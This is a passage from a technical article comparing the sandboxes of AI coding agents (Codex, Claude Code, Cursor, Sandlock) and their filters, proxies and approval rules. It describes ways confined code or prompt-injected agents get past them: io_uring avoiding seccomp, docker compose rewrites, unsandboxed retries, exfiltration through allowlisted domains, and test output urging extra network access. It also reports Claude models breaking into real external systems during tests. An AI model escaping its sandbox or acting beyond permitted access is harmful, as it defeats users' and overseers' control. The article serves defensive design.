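5. Codex sets no_new_privs, installs a seccomp filter and starts pytest.

Step 3 prevents a delayed escape. Git, which keeps a project's history, can run small scripts called hooks whenever the user saves a version. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, the user would later run it outside the sandbox without noticing. Writing a file into cron's folder works the same way. Claude Code and Cursor also protect Git's hooks, along with settings files that could give the agent more access.

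All three defaults are weak at restricting what commands can read. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read the user's private keys unless the user adds a rule against it, so by default only the network restrictions stop a malicious script from stealing them. In October 2026, Cursor added a mode that limits reading to the project, approved folders and the system files that common tools need. Claude Code can also hide a password or access token from a command by giving it a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real value in requests to approved servers. The proxy is a broker in the sense used for browsers, because it lets the confined program use the secret without holding it.

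Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files and its MCP servers, add-on programs that give it more tools, run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. To confine these too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

### Approvals and exits from the sandbox

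Some commands do not work inside these sandboxes. Docker, for example, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so a user may add `docker compose *` to a list of commands that run outside it. But `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, and the agent can edit that file. A prompt injection could make the agent rewrite the file and then run `docker compose` with the user's full access.

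If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but a rule that permits the command also permits the retry. Someone who approves `curl *` to avoid repeated prompts about downloads has also approved running curl without a sandbox. Anthropic provides a strict setting that disables these retries.

All three products can also send approval requests to another AI model instead of the user. In Cursor's recommended mode, a small model reviews commands that need to leave the sandbox, and the user sees a prompt only if that model blocks a command and the agent still tries to run it. Codex has an optional reviewer that refuses requests it rates as critical risks, and if the review fails, the command does not run. These reviewers reduce interruptions, which is useful because people who see dozens of prompts an hour may stop reading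 them. But Cursor warns that its reviewer can allow commands it should block and block commands it should allow. The operating system enforces the sandbox consistently, but a model may decide whether a command runs inside it.

### A short denylist of system calls

The seccomp filter in Codex permits every system call that it does not name. In the February 2026 version of OpenAI's published code, it refused 17 calls outright, including connect, bind, ptrace and the three io_uring calls, and allowed socket and socketpair only for local sockets. In April, the developers restricted two more calls, which read or change another process's memory. This brought the total to 21 restricted calls and left more than 350 numbers in the Linux system-call table unrestricted.

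The filter is mainly meant to block network access, which has proved hard to do by listing calls. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) had to permit recvfrom and pairs of local sockets because cargo clippy, a tool that checks Rust code, could not run without them. In December, the developers permitted sendmsg and recvmsg so that one of Codex's own tools would work. They argued in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025) that keeping a dangerous descriptor away from the process was better than blocking the calls that use it. This is sound as long as the process has not inherited an open internet connection, since sendmsg would work on that too.

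At the end of 2025, Codex on Linux relied on seccomp alone to block the network and on Landlock to protect files, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). The seccomp filter did not block io_uring until OpenAI (2026) added its calls in February. Before then, on machines where io_uring was available, a program could have avoided the filter's ban on `connect` by using io_uring's queue. Codex now also creates a separate network namespace, which would stop such a connection even if the filter missed it.

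The socket rule is the exception in this denylist because it permits one type of socket and refuses all others. It therefore blocks the AF_ALG sockets used to exploit Copy Fail, although OpenAI wrote the rule months before anyone disclosed that bug. But in the February code, Codex installed the filter only if the policy restricted network access. A user who turned on full network access for a download also gave the agent's commands access to AF_ALG, ptrace and io_uring.

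Claude Code's optional filter blocks local sockets and leaves internet traffic to the network namespace, which is nearly the reverse of what Codex's filter does. A command could use a local socket to reach services outside the sandbox. For example, a process that can reach Docker's socket can start a container with access to the whole host.

A sandbox for AI agents can use an allowlist. The filter in evalbox, a Rust library for running code in a sandbox, checks the processor architecture, the flags passed to clone and the type of each socket, then compares every other call with a list of permitted ones. Such a list would block system calls added in newer kernels by default, but it would have to include the calls that compilers and package managers need. The makers of the popular agents have apparently decided that this protection does not justify breaking tools.

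### Fixed rules and run-time decisions in Sandlock

Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's agent sandbox, divides its policy by when the information needed to apply each rule becomes available. If a rule is known before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read, Landlock or seccomp enforces it in the kernel. If the decision depends on something that happens later, the kernel suspends the system call and passes it to a supervisor. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

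| Decision | When Sandlock can decide | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| readable and writable folders | before the start | Landlock |
| permitted TCP ports | before the start | Landlock |
| calls that are always forbidden | before the start | seccomp |
| connection to a particular server | when the program connects | supervisor |
| type of web request | when the program sends it | local proxy |
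| number of processes | when the program creates one | supervisor |

Sandlock looks up each permitted server name once, at the start, and keeps the resulting address, so an attacker who controls the name's DNS entry cannot later point it at a machine inside the user's network. Codex makes only a best-effort check against this attack, which OpenAI says reduces the risk without removing it.

Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method and path. A policy could let a command download packages from a server but not upload anything to it. Sandlock's proxy can read encrypted requests only if the program trusts a certificate from the sandbox. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only the destination.

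The software that runs the agent can attach its own function to Sandlock's supervisor. Sandlock calls this function at certain events, such as when a command starts another program, and the function can then tighten the policy. The function may need to check the program's arguments, but another thread could change them in memory after the check and before the kernel uses them, which is the race described earlier. Sandlock avoids this race by first freezing every thread and process that could change the arguments. If it cannot freeze them, it refuses the call.

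Sandlock can also redirect a command's changes to a separate layer, leaving the original files untouched. When the command ends, the user or the agent's software can apply the changes or discard them. If the agent accidentally ran `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, discarding the changes would keep the original folder intact.

Wang and Zheng measured a start-up time for a trivial command of about 6 ms with Sandlock and about 300 ms with Docker. Sandlock itself added 5 ms of the 6. For an agent that runs 40 short commands in a minute, start-up would take a total of 0.24 seconds with Sandlock and 12 seconds with Docker. The comparison assumes a new container for each command. An agent can avoid most of the delay by keeping one container open, but then all the commands share one policy.

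The Redis database handled about 75,000 write requests a second both with and without Sandlock, and about 76% as many in Docker. Redis ran under fixed rules in that test, so the supervisor had little to do. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The added delay hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

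Wang and Zheng ran ten tests of the rules, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and all ten gave the intended result. These tests show that the rules were in force, but nobody was trying to defeat them. Wang and Zheng also assume that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's own software are trustworthy. Their threat model excludes kernel bugs, so Sandlock is not designed to stop an attack like Copy Fail.

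### Installing packages, then testing without a network

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a library to a JavaScript project and run the tests. The agent first runs `npm install`, which downloads packages and may run scripts that come with them. It then runs `npm test`, which runs the project's code and the new packages. A single policy for both commands would have to permit network access throughout. With Sandlock, each command can have its own:

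| | `npm install` | `npm test` |
|---|---|---|
| Network | downloads from registry.npmjs.org | none |
| Can read | system libraries, the project | system libraries, the project |
| Can write to | the project's package folder and list of versions, npm's cache | a temporary folder |
| Changes afterwards | kept | discarded |

Now suppose one of the packages is malicious. Its install script looks for the user's private keys and fails, because neither policy includes the rest of the home directory. It tries to send the project's source code to the attacker's server, and the supervisor blocks the connection. The script can still put harmful code in the package folder, which `npm test` will run. But the tests run without network access, and Sandlock discards any files the code leaves behind.

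The malicious package can still influence later steps through the test output, which goes back to the model. It could print a message telling the agent that the tests require another download. If the model could choose the policy for its next command, it might grant network access to whatever the message suggests. The software around the model therefore has to choose each policy. Wang and Zheng similarly note that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what one stage passes to the next.

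The separation also helps with prompt injection in general. Wang and Zheng take up a warning about what Simon Willison, a software developer, has called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Write P, U and N for these three properties of a stage. The aim is that no stage i has all of them:

not (Pᵢ and Uᵢ and Nᵢ).

In the example, `npm install` has U and a narrow form of N. If the source code is secret, `npm install` also has P, and its safety depends on how narrow the network rule is. The developer could go further by downloading the packages in an empty folder and copying them into the project afterwards. Sandlock enforces whatever division the developer chooses but cannot check whether it is a good one.

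Alternatively, the agent could run both commands in one sandbox and have Sandlock's function cut off the network when the test program starts. This is convenient but weaker, because the function has to recognise the test program. A malicious install script could run the same code under another name and keep its network access. With two sandboxes, the switch to no network access does not depend on anything the confined code does.

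OpenAI's hosted version of Codex similarly installs dependencies in a set-up phase with network access. It then removes the user's secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user allows network access. During set-up, however, the secrets and the network are both available, so a malicious package that runs a script could steal the secrets.

Claude Code can open the network for one command at a time. In its auto mode, the model lists the servers that a command needs, and a second model reviews the list and the command. If the second model approves, only that command can reach those servers, and only while it runs. The model would list npm's server for `npm install` and no servers for `npm test`. Unlike in the Sandlock example, a model proposes the policy and another model approves it.

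### When a permitted server carries data out

An allowlist of servers has the same weakness as an allowlist of system calls, because a permitted entry may allow more than the author intended. A project may need github.com to download code, but anyone can open an account there and receive uploads. Anthropic warns that such broad entries can let data out. Cursor's built-in list includes github.com and all of googleapis.com, which covers Google's cloud storage and many other services. These defaults let most package managers work immediately, but they are a poor choice for a project with secret code.

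The proxy in Claude Code also relies on the server name that the confined program supplies, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. Because some large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, a program may be able to give the proxy a permitted name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection. A seccomp filter has a similar problem when it receives an address but not the data stored there. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names, but it can then also read everything the program sends.

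Anthropic revised its designs partly because of failures along permitted network routes, according to InfoQ. When OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Missing boundaries and broken ones

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environments to the internet. Anthropic criticised the models for discounting signs that the systems were real. The absence of the boundary everyone relied on matters more for sandbox design. A stricter system-call filter would not have helped, because the kernel was carrying out ordinary network requests that the configuration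 allowed.

A missing boundary and a broken one need different remedies:

| | Missing boundary | Broken boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | wrong setting, failed start-up | bug in the kernel, supervisor or proxy |
| Example | a test machine wrongly connected to the internet | Copy Fail |
| What an attacker needs | ordinary operations | a working exploit |
| Remedy | test the limits before starting, and stop if they fail | fix the bug and reduce the attack surface |
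| Would a separate kernel help? | no | yes, if the bug is in the host's kernel |

Sandboxes for agents can fail to enforce a boundary in several ways. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on. If a policy listed no permitted domains, the package did not properly enforce the network restriction, so the policy that looked strictest could leave the network open. Anthropic has fixed the bug.

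Claude Code also runs commands unconfined by default if its sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is not installed. Users can set it to exit instead. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that agents' sandboxes may fail silently inside containers, which often lack the kernel features or permissions the sandboxes need. Partial protection may be acceptable for a document viewer, but it is less acceptable for an agent that runs unattended, because the user may have stopped reviewing commands on the assumption that the sandbox works.

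A simple test can catch many of these failures. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. Similarly, a request to a server that is not on the allowlist can test the network restrictions. Each test has to run through the same route as the agent's commands, because a command that the user types may run outside the sandbox.

### Whether capable agents need a separate kernel

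Developers disagree about how much protection a correctly configured process sandbox gives. Its supporters have a good case for work on a developer's own machine, where the most likely problems are mistakes, malicious packages and injected instructions. Most of these involve ordinary access to files and servers, which kernel-enforced limits block. The limits add a few milliseconds per command and need no administrator rights. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified Python, make, Node and pytest in Sandlock, although they had to grant some tools access to temporary folders.

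Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) give some support to this view in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They tested four general-purpose assistants, including the popular OpenClaw, which can read a user's email and install add-ons written by strangers. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input and enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processed input. A separate kernel would not by itself fix either fault. Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-known methods from operating systems could prevent many of the weaknesses, but that some of the agents' abilities are insecure by design. They left coding agents out of the study because those usually run in more tightly controlled environments.

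The argument for a separate kernel is that code inside the sandbox may attack the kernel. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who build on its models to run agents' work in isolated machines, such as virtual machines. Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems, considers sandboxes based on Landlock, Seatbelt or bubblewrap unsuitable for platforms that serve many customers. Even Wang and Zheng write that for hostile workloads from several customers, a microVM "remains the right answer".

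Anthropic uses different sandboxes for different products. Willison (2026) lists gVisor for the Claude.ai website, Seatbelt and bubblewrap for Claude Code on a user's machine, and a full virtual machine for Cowork, its desktop agent. The website runs strangers' code on Anthropic's servers, so one escape could affect other customers. Claude Code mainly puts the user's machine at risk, and many of its users can judge the commands it asks them to approve.

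The two sides disagree about how likely an agent, or code that it downloads, is to exploit a kernel bug. Until recently, exploiting one took rare skills, so it was reasonable for a tool on a laptop to leave kernel bugs out of its threat model. But an AI tool has since helped to find Copy Fail, and XBOW's agents have built a Chrome exploit chain within days. Under a denylist like Codex's, an agent with a shell can make several hundred different system calls, far more than a Chrome renderer can. Excluding kernel bugs is becoming hard to justify for a highly capable agent that works unattended, or for code from unknown sources.

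The start-up time of a microVM also matters less for an agent, because the agent can start one at the beginning of a task and keep it for hours. A process sandbox inside the microVM can still give each command its own policy, since the guest has its own Linux kernel with Landlock, seccomp and namespaces. An attacker would then have to escape both the command's sandbox and the virtual machine to reach the host.

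Codex's sandbox is harder to set up inside a container, where the host may not allow bubblewrap to create namespaces. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off the sandbox and relying on the container, but only for trusted projects. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex login. The same theft would be possible in a virtual machine with the same files and an open network connection.
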